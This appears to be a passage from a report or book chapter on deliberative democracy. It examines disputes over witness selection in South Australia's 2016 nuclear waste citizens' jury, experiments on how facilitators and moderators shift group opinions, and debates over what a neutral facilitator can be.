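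The jury's vote selected no witness who could explain the financial modelling behind the plan. DemocracyCo then added three witnesses without the jury's explicit consent, and its reasons were disputed. In InDaily's *Nuclear jurors question witness selection process* (2016), the juror Joanne Waters said the company had suggested it should "even up the witness ratio". Another juror, Brett Aylen, said the facilitators seemed surprised by the choices and wanted more pro-nuclear witnesses, and that he felt a little manipulated. The company's chief executive, Emma Lawson, replied that jurors had written down their questions before voting, and that the additions only filled gaps in the witnesses' coverage of modelling, regulation and the health effects of radiation.

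Both accounts could be true, because anyone who could explain the plan's finances was likely to have worked on it. But they imply different rules for adding witnesses. Anyone can check whether there is a gap by comparing the jurors' questions with the list of witnesses. To even up the sides, an organizer has to label each witness as for or against, which leaves much more room for the organizer's own opinion. Aylen said he would have found the additions more acceptable if DemocracyCo had announced the possibility beforehand.

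### Complaints from both directions

Opponents of the plan suspected that the government had already made up its mind. A commenter who claimed to have been a juror, quoted in Equality-by-Lot's *Testimonies of bias by members of the 2016 SA Nuclear Waste Jury* (2018), wrote that the organizers took every opportunity to push for a yes, "but the more they pushed, the more the jury became suspicious." The online comment is anonymous, but the designers partly confirm that jurors were suspicious. In *Learnings from South Australia's Nuclear Fuel Cycle Jury*, Carson (2017), newDemocracy's research director, writes that much of the government's public material was one-sided. Jurors showed it to the facilitators as proof that the outcome was fixed, and Carson concedes that it made the charge plausible.

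Supporters of the plan complained that the witnesses were stacked against it. Manning objected that the economics panel had four critics, while the person DemocracyCo added to explain the modelling was not an economist. The company also arranged a session for the whole jury with Mike Young, who had chaired the royal commission's committee on the modelling. By Manning's count, Young had 12 minutes and no chance to answer the critic who spoke after him, while economists who opposed the plan had more than 100 minutes across the day. Young called it the most biased process he had ever seen. Manning also thought the jury heard only one of the differing views among Aboriginal people.

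The jury rejected the plan, and about two-thirds of its members opposed it under any circumstances. Nigel McBride, chief executive of the South Australian Business Chamber, then complained that small organizations with "very strong negative agendas" had skewed the process, and that nobody could reach an informed decision on such a subject in 40 hours. He had told InDaily before the verdict that anti-nuclear views were overrepresented, so his complaint was not just a reaction to losing. But he had also said that DemocracyCo was neutral and entitled to add witnesses if major evidence was missing.

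The government had appointed a five-member advisory board to ensure that the juries were fair. InDaily's *REVEALED* (2016) reports that the board considered the first jury a success but found the size of the second "problematic" and criticised the selection and management of witnesses. The board also noted concerns that some jurors had pressured others during the writing of the minority report. It stressed that it had chosen neither the jury method nor the two organizations. This is a fair defence, but it suggests that the board, which was responsible for fairness, arrived after others had made some of the most important decisions. Carson adds that newDemocracy first met the board on the morning of the first jury, and that newDemocracy itself never had the final say on process.

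### What the organizers would change

In hindsight, Carson thinks newDemocracy should have held seven local juries of 40 to 50 people for three or four days, and then brought them together. Each jury could have heard different witnesses. This would also have helped test whether the choice of witnesses steered the juries, since one that heard more critics might have reached a different conclusion. If all seven had rejected the plan, complaints about the witnesses would have been much weaker.

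The government allowed six months for the whole consultation, which Carson thinks needed two years. On the second jury's first day, speakers defended the commission's procedures instead of describing the concrete bunker the state would build several hundred metres underground. Jurors therefore knew less than the organizers had expected when they wrote their questions and chose witnesses to answer them. Carson would now have a jury meet on six days, about three weeks apart, with experts returning several times.

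Better voting rules would also have helped. Jurors could have agreed on the main questions first and then voted on witnesses for each one, with each juror placing at most one sticker per name. That would have guaranteed a witness to explain the modelling. A rule announced at the start could have let the organizer add witnesses to fill any remaining gaps, unless the jury voted them down. Opposing witnesses also need similar speaking time and a right of reply, because adding a supporter does little for balance if the critics speak for eight times as long.

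None of these changes would have dealt with factions. Some jurors put red dots on their name tags to signal a no, and newDemocracy recorded about 30 comments from jurors who felt intimidated. Carson sees this as a refusal to deliberate. It may also have been a reasonable response from jurors who believed the government wasn't listening, though it was hard on those who disagreed with them.

### What a verdict against the plan proves

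newDemocracy took the verdict as an answer to its critics. Its executive director, Iain Walker, told InDaily that those who had called the jury fixed needed to "eat their words". He was right that the government could not dictate the result. A sponsor that wanted a guaranteed yes would hardly have let jurors choose most of the witnesses or asked a question that allowed them to refuse.

But organizers can push a jury towards a plan and fail. If 80 per cent of jurors would have voted no after a fair process, and a slanted one reduced this to two-thirds, the organizers would have shifted votes without changing the verdict. The push could also have backfired, if the commenter on Equality-by-Lot was right that the organizers' behaviour turned jurors against the plan.

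Complaints from both sides also don't show that a process was fair. Here the complaints were mostly about different things. The government's publicity probably favoured the plan, while the economics panel favoured its critics, and there is no reason to think that these biases cancelled out.

The make-up of the jury may also have mattered. *Facts alone do not convince South Australians*, from the industry news service World Nuclear News, objects that the supposedly random selection was weighted towards people who had opted in. Manning suspects that people who loathe nuclear power were more willing to give up three weekends. Carson replies that about 5 per cent of jurors held strong views, about the same share as in the wider population. The organizers had matched the jury to the public on demographics but not on attitudes to nuclear waste, so milder opponents could still have been overrepresented.

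The substitution test applies most clearly to the three extra witnesses. An equally competent organizer who opposed the plan might have let the vote stand, and the jury would have heard less about the modelling. But jurors rejected the plan even with the extra witnesses, so they would very likely have rejected it without them. The dispute over witnesses therefore matters more for how much jurors knew than for which side won.

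The government took months to drop the plan. In November 2016 Weatherill promised a referendum at some future date. InDaily's *There’s no foreseeable opportunity for this* reports that by June 2017 he had declared the plan "dead", though he did not regret consulting the jury. He said this was because the plan could not work without support from both main parties, and he accused the opposition Liberals of changing their position. The jury probably made it easier for politicians to abandon the plan, but it was not the only cause.

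### Equal numbers when most experts agree

Choosing equal numbers of witnesses from each side can mislead members about how divided the experts are. Suppose 90 of 100 specialists think that a repository would be safe and 10 do not. A panel with two from each side would make this look like an even split. Drawing five of the 100 at random would be more proportionate, but there is a 58 per cent chance that the panel would include no dissenter, in which case members could not question the minority's best argument.

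A better solution is to include a dissenter and tell members how common the dissenter's view is among specialists. This requires a definition of a specialist, and a survey or a review of the research, because each side will give its own estimate. Counting specialists would not have settled the dispute over the commission's model in South Australia. Manning pointed out that professors of economics had reviewed the model, but the critics on the panel could reply that a favourable review doesn't prove that an untested market exists.

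As in a briefing, giving each side equal treatment suits arguments about values better than claims of fact, but there may be more than two sides. All the witnesses Roberts and colleagues interviewed disliked the Scottish format of two speakers for wind farms and two against, mostly because they thought it too simple. The English climate summit of 2007 had no opposing speaker. Leaving one out is defensible when the question is whether the climate is warming, but people who accept the science can still disagree about what a government should do.

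The Irish Citizens' Assembly treated experts and advocates as separate groups when it considered the Eighth Amendment, the clause of the constitution that banned nearly all abortions. A judge chaired the assembly, and a group of academics and practitioners advised on the choice of experts, who covered law, medicine and ethics. Members also heard from 17 advocacy groups and churches on both sides. Separating the two groups allows an organizer to balance the advocates by position and choose the experts for their knowledge.

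Opponents of abortion still called the assembly biased. Separating the roles cannot entirely prevent this, because knowledge and opinion often go together. The doctors who know most about how abortion works in practice are usually those who provide it, and few of them want it banned. Their evidence is useful to members, but hearing it gives one side more speakers than are officially counted as advocates. In the 2018 referendum, 66 per cent of voters chose to remove the amendment, so the witnesses probably had not led members far from public opinion, though the result doesn't show that the choice of witnesses was fair.

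### When expert influence becomes undue

Newig reviewed 92 empirical studies in *Does Expert Input Unduly Shape Citizens' Assemblies?* and found substantial evidence that experts influence both the discussions and the recommendations. He argues that this influence becomes undue only under certain conditions. Experts can frame the issue, set the agenda or benefit from members' deference to authority, and they know things that members cannot check. Facilitators who mediate between the experts and the members can add to the experts' influence.

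Newig finds these effects strongest when time is short, the subject is highly technical, or the selection of experts is opaque or too narrow. Members who had more time, competing experts, protection for their autonomy and neutral facilitators were able to reinterpret what the experts told them and reach independent judgments. It is hard to know which of these conditions matters most, because a well-funded assembly is likely to have several at once.

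The second South Australian jury was rushed, its subject was highly technical, and people on both sides distrusted the selection of witnesses. Newig's findings would therefore suggest a high risk of undue influence, yet the jurors rejected the recommendation of the state's official experts. They may have exercised independent judgment, or they may have deferred to the critics they had chosen. To find out which, researchers would have to ask jurors to explain both sides' arguments, since someone who merely deferred to an expert will usually struggle to state the opposing case.

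### The Dutch climate assembly

Members of the Dutch national climate assembly, which met between January and September 2025, decided as far as possible what information they wanted and which experts and stakeholders to invite. In *The Experts the People Want*, Jacobs, Sipma and Praprotnik designed a survey experiment to test whether knowing this makes the wider public trust the experts' information more. A random half of the respondents read that the members had chosen the information and the experts. The other half read only that experts had informed the members. The conference abstract gives no results.

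The experiment can show whether it helps to tell people that members chose the experts. It is a weaker test of members' choice against organizers' choice, because the second description leaves out who chose them. Some respondents may assume that the government did, and others may not think about it. A third group, told that the organizers had chosen the experts, would allow a direct comparison.

Even a large gain in trust would not show that members choose better witnesses. The public might well trust a panel more because ordinary citizens had picked it, without knowing that it lacked anyone who could explain the plan's finances, as South Australia's panel did.

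## How far facilitators move groups: the experiments

Members discuss in small groups what they have read and heard, and researchers can test a facilitator's influence by randomly assigning facilitators to these groups. In São Tomé and Príncipe, groups gave different answers depending on who led them. At Yale, moderators who argued for an unpopular option from a script raised its share of the vote by 12 to 20 percentage points. Where moderators did not give their opinions, the measured effects range from none to fairly large.

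### Local leaders in São Tomé and Príncipe

São Tomé and Príncipe is a small island state off the west coast of Africa. In 2004, after a military coup, its government held a national forum on economic priorities, with meetings at 56 sites. Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006) used the forum as a field experiment. The organizers randomly chose 41 discussion leaders from a pool of public officials and civil society figures, and randomly assigned them to 148 groups of about 15 to 20 people. Each group worked through a fixed list of questions, such as whether to spend money on local clinics or on hospitals. The researchers analysed twelve of these questions.

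Many leaders ran several groups, and groups with the same leader were more alike than other groups. Because the assignment was random, this indicates that the leaders made a difference. On many of the questions, the leader's identity accounted for over a third of the variation in the groups' answers.

Part of any such figure comes from chance. If you sorted 148 groups under 41 meaningless labels, the labels would still account for about 27 per cent of the variation on average (40 ÷ 147). A raw share of one third on a single question would therefore be weak evidence, but the result is more convincing because it recurs on many questions.

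The leaders also wrote down their groups' answers, which makes the effect harder to interpret. If eight people in a group lean towards hospitals and seven towards clinics, and nobody calls a vote, one leader might write "hospitals" and another "clinics" after hearing the same discussion. The experiment can't show whether leaders changed people's minds or recorded their own reading of the discussion. The two are equally misleading for a government that sees only the written answers, but they need different remedies.

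### Whether leaders got their own way

A leader can influence a group without pulling it towards the leader's own opinion, for instance by letting the loudest person win. Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu therefore compared the groups' answers with the views of 19 leaders, recorded about a week after the meetings. Imai and Yamamoto reanalysed five of the questions in *Causal Inference with Differential Measurement Error*. For example, 71 per cent of groups chose roads between major centres when their leader favoured them, compared with 51 per cent when their leader favoured village roads.

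| Question | Gap between groups whose leaders held opposite views | Misreporting the result could survive |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals or local clinics | 50 points | 14.2% |
| Secondary or primary schools | 35 points | 24.6% |
| Roads between centres or village roads | 19 points | – |
| Invest or spend a windfall | 9 points | 5.6% |
| Public transport or road improvement | 0.2 points | 0.2% |

The gaps vary widely, and the largest probably depends on very few people. Fewer than a fifth of the recorded views favoured clinics, which would be only three or four leaders if the 19 ran similar numbers of groups.

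Imai and Yamamoto raise two objections to reading these gaps as the effect of leaders' opinions. The organizers could assign leaders at random, but they could not assign the leaders' opinions. Leaders who prefer hospitals may also be better educated, for example, and more persuasive for that reason. The timing is a bigger problem, because a leader might have adopted the group's view during the meeting, or reported it afterwards as their own to look effective. Leaders who worried about seeming partisan had an incentive to report a view that differed from the group's.

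The last column of the table shows the most misreporting of this kind at which each result still holds. The hospital result holds if the share of pro-hospital leaders recorded as pro-clinic and the share of pro-clinic leaders recorded as pro-hospital add up to no more than 14.2 per cent. Above that, leaders may not have pulled groups towards their own view. Without assuming a limit on misreporting, Imai and Yamamoto could not rule out a zero effect on any of the five questions, even when they assumed that leaders misreported only by moving towards their group's answer.

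Imai and Yamamoto also tried to narrow the range with a pre-forum survey of 266 citizens, assuming that leaders held similar views to the public. That assumption implies that a leader who favoured roads between centres made a group 46 to 75 points *less* likely to choose them. They admit that the assumption is tenuous. Officials and civil society figures probably had different preferences from the average citizen, which is more plausible than groups rejecting their leaders' preferences on such a scale.

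Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu had anticipated the problem with the timing, and replied that it would arise only if leaders strongly influenced their groups and were also easily swayed by them, which would be an odd combination. This is a reasonable answer, but it doesn't cover leaders who had firm opinions and misreported them. Neither objection affects the finding that the leader's identity mattered, because that comparison doesn't use the leaders' opinions. The evidence that leaders moved groups toward their own opinions is suggestive for schools and hospitals, but there is almost none for public transport.

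### Scripted moderators at Yale

Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, avoided the timing problem by assigning the opinions. In 2007 the 107 students in Vreeland's introductory politics course voted on their own writing and exam requirements, and the majority decision bound the whole class. Before each vote they discussed the options for 15 minutes in 24 groups of four to six. Twelve graduate students moderated the groups. The students didn't know they were taking part in an experiment, and they voted by secret ballot, so moderators couldn't control what was recorded.

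In each discussion, the moderator was randomly assigned to stay neutral or to argue for one of the options. Moderators who argued read out three short statements, at the beginning, halfway through and at the end, and could otherwise only nod or shake their heads. Those arguing for one long paper instead of several short ones first said that having ideas is the hardest part and that the long paper would need only one. They then said that mastering a single topic would help in the exam, and finally that learning to expand a draft was valuable.

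Most students preferred three short papers to one short paper and one long one, and preferred a midterm and a final exam to a single exam on everything. The table shows the vote for the less popular option in each case.

| Less popular option | Neutral moderator | Moderator argued against it | Moderator argued for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One short and one long paper | 17% (7 of 41) | 3% (1 of 34) | 38% (12 of 32) |
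| One exam on everything | 6% (3 of 49) | 0% (0 of 31) | 19% (5 of 27) |

A moderator's support raised the vote for the long paper by about 20 points. It raised the vote for the single exam by only 12 points but lowered the vote for the popular alternative by 20, and the two figures differ because two students ended up indifferent. The effect on the long paper looks a little stronger when starting positions are taken into account, because its supporters grew from 4 to 12 in groups whose moderator argued for it but fell from 8 to 7 in neutral groups.

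These are small numbers, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the first result runs from just above zero to 41 points. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because each script went to a whole group and students who have just argued with one another don't vote independently. Spada and Vreeland see no need to adjust for the grouping because they formed the groups at random, but only about seven groups heard the case for the long paper, so one persuasive student could account for a noticeable part of the difference.

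Moderators who argued for the popular option gained fewer points, but they also had less room to gain them. In neutral groups, 83 per cent already voted for the short papers, so moderators could add at most 17 points, and they added 14. For the two exams, they added about 3 points out of a possible 6. The 14-point gain is no longer statistically significant once the analysis allows for students' initial preferences. The experiment therefore can't show whether moderators are better at winning support for an unpopular option than for a popular one. To find out, researchers would need a question on which opinion starts out evenly divided.

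### The effect of taking turns

Some of the Yale groups also had a strict speaking rule, again assigned at random. Everyone had to get a chance to speak before anyone spoke twice, with two minutes for a first turn and one minute for each of the next two. In the other groups, students spoke as they liked.

In the discussion of papers, the strict rule raised the vote for the less popular option by 17 points, whatever the moderator said. In the same calculation, a moderator's arguments for that option raised it by 21 points. An apparently neutral rule had almost as much influence as open advocacy. In the discussion of exams, the rule lowered the vote for the popular option by 8 points, which could easily be due to chance. Spada and Vreeland suggest that there were too few dissenters on exams for equal turns to help them.

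Facilitators are supposed to make sure that everyone can speak, so a shift in opinion caused by equal turns is not in itself steering. Under the substitution test, replacing the facilitator would not change the result if every competent facilitator enforced equal turns. Enforcing them only at tables where the quiet members hold the view the facilitator favors is steering. A written rule for all tables takes that choice away from the facilitator, although the organizer still chooses the rule.

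### How far the Yale result applies elsewhere

Students may be easier to persuade than other adults, though Spada and Vreeland cite conflicting evidence on this. They also give reasons to expect larger effects outside the university. The students cared about the decision and understood it thoroughly, while only a small minority of people in a participatory budget understand the city's finances. The moderators had never taught the students in their groups and could not affect their grades, whereas the moderator of a community meeting may be an official or a donor's representative.

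The scripts limited the moderators too, and some said they felt paralysed. Spada had seen moderators act with much less restraint in Porto Alegre, Brazil, where he attended the weekly meetings of the participatory budgeting council in 2009. They interrupted, shouted, and warned people that the city government would not fund their projects if they criticised it.

It is less clear why the scripts worked. Each one combined an endorsement with arguments, and some of the arguments were good. In the script for the long paper, the moderator reminded students that they could use the short paper as a draft, so they would need ideas for only one topic. The professor had already told the whole class this, but a reminder just before a vote could change a sensible person's mind, whoever gave it. The students may have deferred to the moderator, or they may have been better informed about one option. A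 follow-up could have moderators read the same arguments without endorsing anything, or have a student make them. If the votes shifted just as much, the remedy would be to brief participants fully on the options rather than to keep the moderator silent.

Spada and Vreeland report that in a laboratory experiment by Park (2012), moderators whom participants believed to be more expert had more influence, suggesting that participants defer to expertise. Organizers of mini-publics like to hire facilitators who know the subject, and local organizations often supply people who work on it. A former teacher running a table on school funding may therefore unintentionally influence the group more than a professional facilitator would.

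### Moderators who keep their opinions to themselves

In the largest test of facilitation, moderators stated no opinions. Cynthia Farrar, who also led the New Haven experiment on the airport and tax sharing, ran three experiments with colleagues in 2004 and 2005, involving 3,128 people in 330 groups across 25 American states. *The Effect of Discussion Group Composition on Policy Preferences*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomized trials, reports that the second and third experiments varied how actively moderators intervened, and that this made no difference to participants' opinions.

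With 2,407 people, those two experiments would very likely have detected a shift as large as the one at Yale. But they compared the average active moderator with the average passive one. If half of the active moderators had nudged their groups to the left and half to the right, the averages would still have matched. The São Tomé method, which tests whether groups with the same leader resemble each other, could have detected this. Farrar and colleagues also assigned moderators to groups at random, so the same check would be possible if any of the moderators ran more than one group.

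Having a moderator may matter more than how active the moderator is. In an experiment by Fulwider (2005), which Spada and Vreeland also describe, people were more likely to change their opinions in groups with a moderator than in groups without one. These changes were not necessarily in a particular direction. Moderators might have this effect by getting people to take opposing arguments seriously, or just by keeping them talking for longer.

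The clearest evidence that a neutral moderator's instructions can change opinions comes from Geneva. In March 2012, 122 students discussed whether foreigners who had lived there legally for at least eight years should be able to vote and stand for office. Baccaro, Bächtiger and Deville (2014), in *Small Differences that Matter*, randomly divided the students into twelve groups and trained the moderators only to manage requests to speak. Only the instructions differed. Some groups had to state and justify a position in their opening remarks, while others introduced themselves without taking one. The rest discussed relevant values and facts first and took positions after about 40 minutes.

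| Opening instruction | Average change in support (0–10 scale) | Average size of change, in either direction | Remarks arguing for more rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| State and justify a position | 0.0 | 1.0 | 13% |
| Discuss values and facts first | +0.1 | 1.2 | 8% |
| Introduce yourself, take no position | −1.4 | 1.8 | 2% |

Support for foreigners' rights fell by 1.4 points in the groups that began without positions, and hardly changed on average in the others. The groups without positions were also the only ones that didn't learn any facts. Baccaro and colleagues think that people are reluctant to back down from positions they have taken in public, which would explain why the first instruction produced the least change. That instruction also produced far more arguments in favour of foreigners' rights. About 44 per cent of the participants were foreign citizens, and it may have been awkward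 to argue for excluding people who were present.

In the groups that didn't take positions at the outset, people's opinions moved towards what the other members had thought at the start. Baccaro and colleagues estimate that support would have risen if the typical fellow member had begun above 7.7 on the scale, so the result doesn't show that delaying positions turns people against foreigners. The delay seems to have made people more open to influence from the rest of the group, but with only four groups per instruction, chance differences in membership may have decided the direction of the change. An organizer who knew a panel's starting opinions could still exploit this by asking for positions at the outset to keep opinions where they were, or by delaying them to let the majority view spread.

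### What makes a facilitator's influence large

Moderators at Yale who stated an opinion had large effects, even though they said little and their students knew the subject well. In the American experiments, moderators expressed no views and had no measurable effect on average, however active they were. Telling facilitators to keep their opinions to themselves is therefore probably the most useful single precaution. Most professional facilitators already do this, and it requires no extra resources.

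Facilitators can also influence a result by controlling the record. In São Tomé, leaders could affect the result without persuading anyone, because participants had no easy way to check what a leader had written. A confidential questionnaire, as in a deliberative poll, records participants' views without relying on the facilitator. Groups that need a joint text can vote on the wording, or at least read it before anyone submits it.

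Information probably matters as well, though the evidence is less direct. The American participants received a briefing, watched introductory videos and put questions to a balanced panel of experts. The groups in São Tomé had a plenary session run by one of the leaders, and then the list of questions. People with few other sources of information have more reason to rely on the person in charge. But the two events also differed in their leaders, their subjects and who kept the record, so nobody can tell how much of the contrast is due to information. The Yale students also moved, although they were well informed.

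Trained neutral moderators seem to reduce some distortions that arise in groups without them. Spada and Vreeland cite a 2008 study by Pierce, Neeley and Budziak, who found that neutral moderators made people more likely to see the procedure as fair. In laboratory experiments, groups without moderators tend to drift to extremes, while moderated groups in deliberative polls do not. *Deliberative Distortions*, an analysis of 21 deliberative polls, found no strong or regular distortion. Members' opinions became very slightly more alike, but they moved slightly away from the extremes and from the views of the socially advantaged members. These results can't be attributed to moderators alone, because deliberative polls also have balanced briefings and expert panels.

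Spada and Vreeland offer a less flattering explanation for the absence of a drift to extremes. Many professional moderators have trained in conflict resolution and want participants to have a pleasant day, so they may prefer agreement to polarization and unintentionally guide groups towards agreement. If so, groups avoid extremes partly because of who moderates them. Comparing these moderators' groups with one another would not reveal the effect, because nearly all moderators with that training would share the preference.

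Spada and Vreeland recommend warning participants that moderators can influence them, asking moderators for their views beforehand and assigning them to groups at random. Where moderators have a lot at stake, they suggest putting several with opposing views in the same group. They tested none of these measures. A warning costs little but might make people suspicious of a fair moderator, while extra moderators at every table would be expensive. Random assignment stops an interest group from placing its own people at particular tables, though it does not make any moderator less biased. If one moderator in ten pushed as hard as those at Yale, the overall result would move by only about 2 points.

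Gastil (2018), in *The Lessons and Limitations of Experiments in Democratic Deliberation*, argues that no realistic experiment can capture the full complexity of deliberative theory. Even a modest change in design would improve the evidence on facilitators. An organizer could ask every facilitator to fill in the members' questionnaire privately before the event, assign facilitators to tables at random and publish the results for each table. This would repeat the São Tomé experiment without its two main weaknesses, because facilitators' views would be on record before they met their groups, and members would record their own answers.

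## Whether a facilitator can be neutral

A facilitator who never gives an opinion still influences the discussion through many small decisions. Westin and Montgomerie (2024), in *Negotiating Authority in Facilitation Practice*, criticize researchers for mostly describing facilitators as neutral, which hides this influence. Part of the problem is that "neutral" can mean at least three things.

### Three meanings of neutrality

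A facilitator can be neutral by staying silent on the substance, treating all speakers equally, or having no effect on the outcome, but these often conflict in practice.

Suppose seven members are discussing whether to close a town centre to cars. Five are in favour, and one of them says that shops in a neighbouring town doubled their sales after a similar closure. The briefing puts the rise at 2 per cent. If the facilitator says nothing, they have given no opinion and treated everyone alike, but the closure may win votes because of a false figure. Suppose the facilitator instead asks where the figure comes from, and the speaker doesn't know. Nobody else has had to give a source. The facilitator then asks the two members who haven't spoken for their views. One says that her husband can't walk from the nearest bus stop, and two supporters change their minds. The facilitator still hasn't expressed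 an opinion, but has treated speakers differently and probably changed the vote.

Asking everyone for a source would be formally more equal, but it would be harder on the woman than on someone arguing from statistics, because she could hardly produce a source for her husband's difficulties. Equal rules can also change outcomes, as the strict speaking turns at Yale did.

Whether a facilitator has an effect can only be judged against some alternative. Carcasson (2022), in *The Case for Principled Impartiality in a Hyper-Partisan World*, points out that a facilitator could be completely impartial only by never intervening, which would defeat the purpose of having one. The substitution test offers a more realistic comparison. The facilitator in the example passes if an opponent of the closure would have asked the same questions, so it matters whether the facilitator would also have challenged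 a false figure from the other side.

### Guarding inclusion and guiding the discussion

The political theorist Claudia Landwehr describes the facilitator as an impartial intermediary whose job includes enforcing the rules, keeping emotions in check and summing up. According to Huttunen's *Facilitators as guardians of inclusion?*, Landwehr's most important standard is that all members take part and the group hears a range of opinions. By that standard, the facilitator in the example was right to turn to the quiet members.

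A facilitator can't notice a missing opinion without some idea of which opinions ought to be there, and that is a judgment about the substance of the issue. One facilitator might think of disabled residents and another of delivery drivers. A good solution is to take the list of positions from the briefing, so that facilitators don't have to rely on their own politics.

Alfred Moore, another theorist, calls facilitation "following from the front". Facilitators have to make deliberation happen without dominating it, and Moore thinks this tension is unavoidable. But following and leading can look the same. If a facilitator asks whether the group is ready to move on and everyone nods, they may be ready or may just be agreeing out of politeness.

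Westin and Montgomerie analysed 15 online meetings in which Swedish agencies worked with interest groups on policies for forestry and large carnivores. These were not mini-publics, but they show how facilitators lead by deciding the order of speakers and topics, framing the subject, and ending discussions. In one meeting, two participants were debating when to count wolves, and the facilitator suggested that they drop the question and call each other later. In another, the facilitator asked what format future meetings should have. When a participant asked for his own view, he turned the question back to the group. He then kept the decision for himself by closing the discussion and saying that the organizers would consider the comments when planning.

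Their answer to the objection draws on the theorist Mark Warren, who argues that authority is compatible with democracy if the people subject to it can question it and get reasons. A facilitator can therefore say openly that it is time to move on, explain why and ask whether anyone objects. This probably works better with representatives of hunting and conservation groups than with people just chosen by lottery, many of whom won't object to anything on their first day. Organizers should therefore also ask those people privately.

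### Offsetting inequality

Oliver Escobar's doctoral thesis, *Transformative practices*, examined the political work of people who organise public participation in Scottish local partnerships. Much of their influence comes from routine work that participants never see, such as planning the agenda and arranging the room. In a conversation with the facilitator Rosa Zubizarreta (Zubizarreta and Escobar, *Opening the black box*, 2024), Escobar argues that no setting is natural, so the artificial setting of such meetings is no reason to dismiss what happens in them, as people often do. Even a supposedly free discussion follows rules, which favour people who already speak well.

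This is a good argument against the idea that removing the facilitator would make a discussion neutral. It doesn't show that any particular design is fair, and Escobar accepts that facilitators need scrutiny as well as support.

Escobar also believes that facilitators should actively alter the inequalities of power that people bring into the room. *Inequality is Always in the Room* supports this by arguing that deliberation can increase such inequalities even when the procedure looks equal. Fung, one of the evaluators of the AmericaSpeaks forums, has similarly argued that ideas of "proper" speaking count against people who have an accent, talk softly or get emotional.

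The strongest argument against this view is that facilitators must decide who is disadvantaged, and their political views may determine whom they choose. At a table with one landlord and six tenants, one facilitator might help the tenants because landlords have more power in society, while another might help the landlord because he is outnumbered. Both would sincerely be trying to offset inequality, but they would push the discussion in opposite directions.

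Sprain and Carcasson (2013), in *Democratic engagement through the ethic of passionate impartiality*, offer a way round this. They trained student facilitators at Colorado State University to take no side on the issue but to insist on inclusion and good information. The students should bring in any relevant view that is underrepresented, which often means a conservative or business view. They can do so in several ways:

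1. Ask to hear from someone who hasn't spoken yet.
2. Ask the group which perspectives are missing and what those people might say.
3. Ask someone to speak for a particular absent group, such as small business owners.
4. Describe what an absent person might say, and ask the group to respond.

Sprain and Carcasson admit that each step is a little less impartial than the one before. The facilitator never gives a personal opinion, but at the fourth step members hear an argument from the person in charge and may mistake it for that person's own view. It would be safer to use that step only for positions in the briefing.

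They treat false claims similarly. The facilitator can ask whether anyone knows of conflicting evidence, or refer to the background materials. To be even-handed, the facilitator would have to do this for every important claim that the materials contradict, including those that help the side they privately prefer.

Sprain and Carcasson concede that facilitators could abuse this power. They think the need for a good reputation will restrain facilitators, but hardly anyone notices when a facilitator follows up one remark and ignores another.

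### What facilitators do in practice

In Magdeburg, Germany, researchers ran three small mini-publics on how to make the city centre more pedestrian-friendly. All three had the same question, briefing and three-hour limit. One had no facilitator. In another, a facilitator led varied exercises in pairs and small groups, and had members phone acquaintances who might disagree with them. In the third, members sat in a row and spoke one at a time to the facilitator, who wrote their points on flip charts. The last two columns show average survey scores, where a higher score means more of what the column measures.

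| Format | Members | Time used | How different the perspectives were | Willing to act with others for the city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No facilitator | 5 | 1 h 45 min | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| Varied exercises | 7 | 2 h 30 min | 1.3 | 4.9 |
| One member at a time | 5 | 2 h 45 min | 4.2 | 3.2 |

The groups were tiny, so these differences may come from who happened to be in each one. But they suggest that a facilitator's style can affect how much disagreement members notice, even if the facilitator has no view on pedestrians. Neither facilitator made speaking time noticeably more equal, and in each of the three groups the two people who spoke least were women.

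The group without a facilitator soon had something like one. A man proposed a procedure, and nobody objected, although some members looked doubtful. He went on to speak for 31 per cent of the time. The group made a woman its scribe after he remarked that women usually have better handwriting. She used the answer form to keep everyone on the topic until she had enough detail. This supports Zubizarreta's view that removing the facilitator leaves the power in a group unchallenged.

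Scotland's first national assembly had facilitators throughout, but their quality ranged from excellent to poor. For the Scottish Government's *Citizens' Assembly of Scotland* research report, researchers coded a sample of recorded small-group discussions. Facilitators asked members to justify their demands only 12 per cent of the time. If this is a share of facilitators' contributions, as the report's figure for invitations to speak is, then about one contribution in eight asked for a reason, and the figure doesn't show how many demands went unchallenged. Only 6 per cent of demands came with a reason that clearly supported them, but members gave more reasons when facilitators asked for them.

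Facilitators were less restrained with their own ideas, taking a position 15 per cent of the time and introducing a new idea more than 31 per cent of the time. The report describes this as an attempt to steer the conversation. They may sometimes have been trying to bring in missing perspectives, and the percentages don't show whether the ideas favoured one side.

The organizers and facilitators also strongly emphasized finding "common ground". Most of the facilitators the researchers interviewed thought members had faced too little challenge. One organizer disagreed, valuing the respectful conversations between strangers more than a forensic examination of evidence. Encouraging agreement gives an advantage to proposals that nobody much minds over those that some members want badly and others oppose, though it may seem neutral because it doesn't favour any policy in advance.

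The Global Assembly, an online assembly of 100 people from around the world, tried to control facilitation with detailed scripts. For *Global facilitation revisited*, Morán, Stasiak and colleagues interviewed 19 of the assembly's 20 small-group facilitators. One called the script a "bible", and at first facilitators read some questions out word for word. After a few weeks they began asking the organizers for changes, and some extended activities or dropped exercises that their groups couldn't manage online.

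The scripts didn't produce much debate. Some members seemed to paraphrase the information they had received, which several facilitators thought was one-sided. In the final survey, 55 per cent of the 70 respondents thought that only a few other members held different views from theirs, and 21 per cent thought that none did.

Translation gave facilitators another kind of influence, since 64 per cent of members needed it. Some facilitators suspected that translators or local hosts were reporting answers that members hadn't given, and a few corrected the translations themselves. Their corrections could preserve what a member had said or distort it further, and the rest of the group couldn't easily tell which.

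It would help to know whether facilitators can judge their own fairness. Huttunen surveyed 20 professional and non-professional facilitators at a Finnish deliberative poll in November 2023 and compared their answers with members' ratings of the discussions. The conference abstract gives no results. If facilitators' ratings turn out to be much higher than members', organizers should be wary of relying on facilitator debriefings alone.

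### Safeguards for each kind of neutrality

Silence on the substance is the easiest kind of neutrality to protect, because members can hear when a facilitator breaks it. Training helps make it a habit. Sprain and Carcasson's students attend a day-long workshop, run practice forums and get written feedback from a mentor. They also transcribe a video of themselves and explain why they intervened when they did. In *Importance of Facilitation*, Carson (2017) questions the common assumption that anyone who can run a focus group or a public meeting can run a mini-public. Scotland's experience supports her. Its facilitators came from fields as different as market research and community work, and some relied more on their existing skills than on any training from the organizers.

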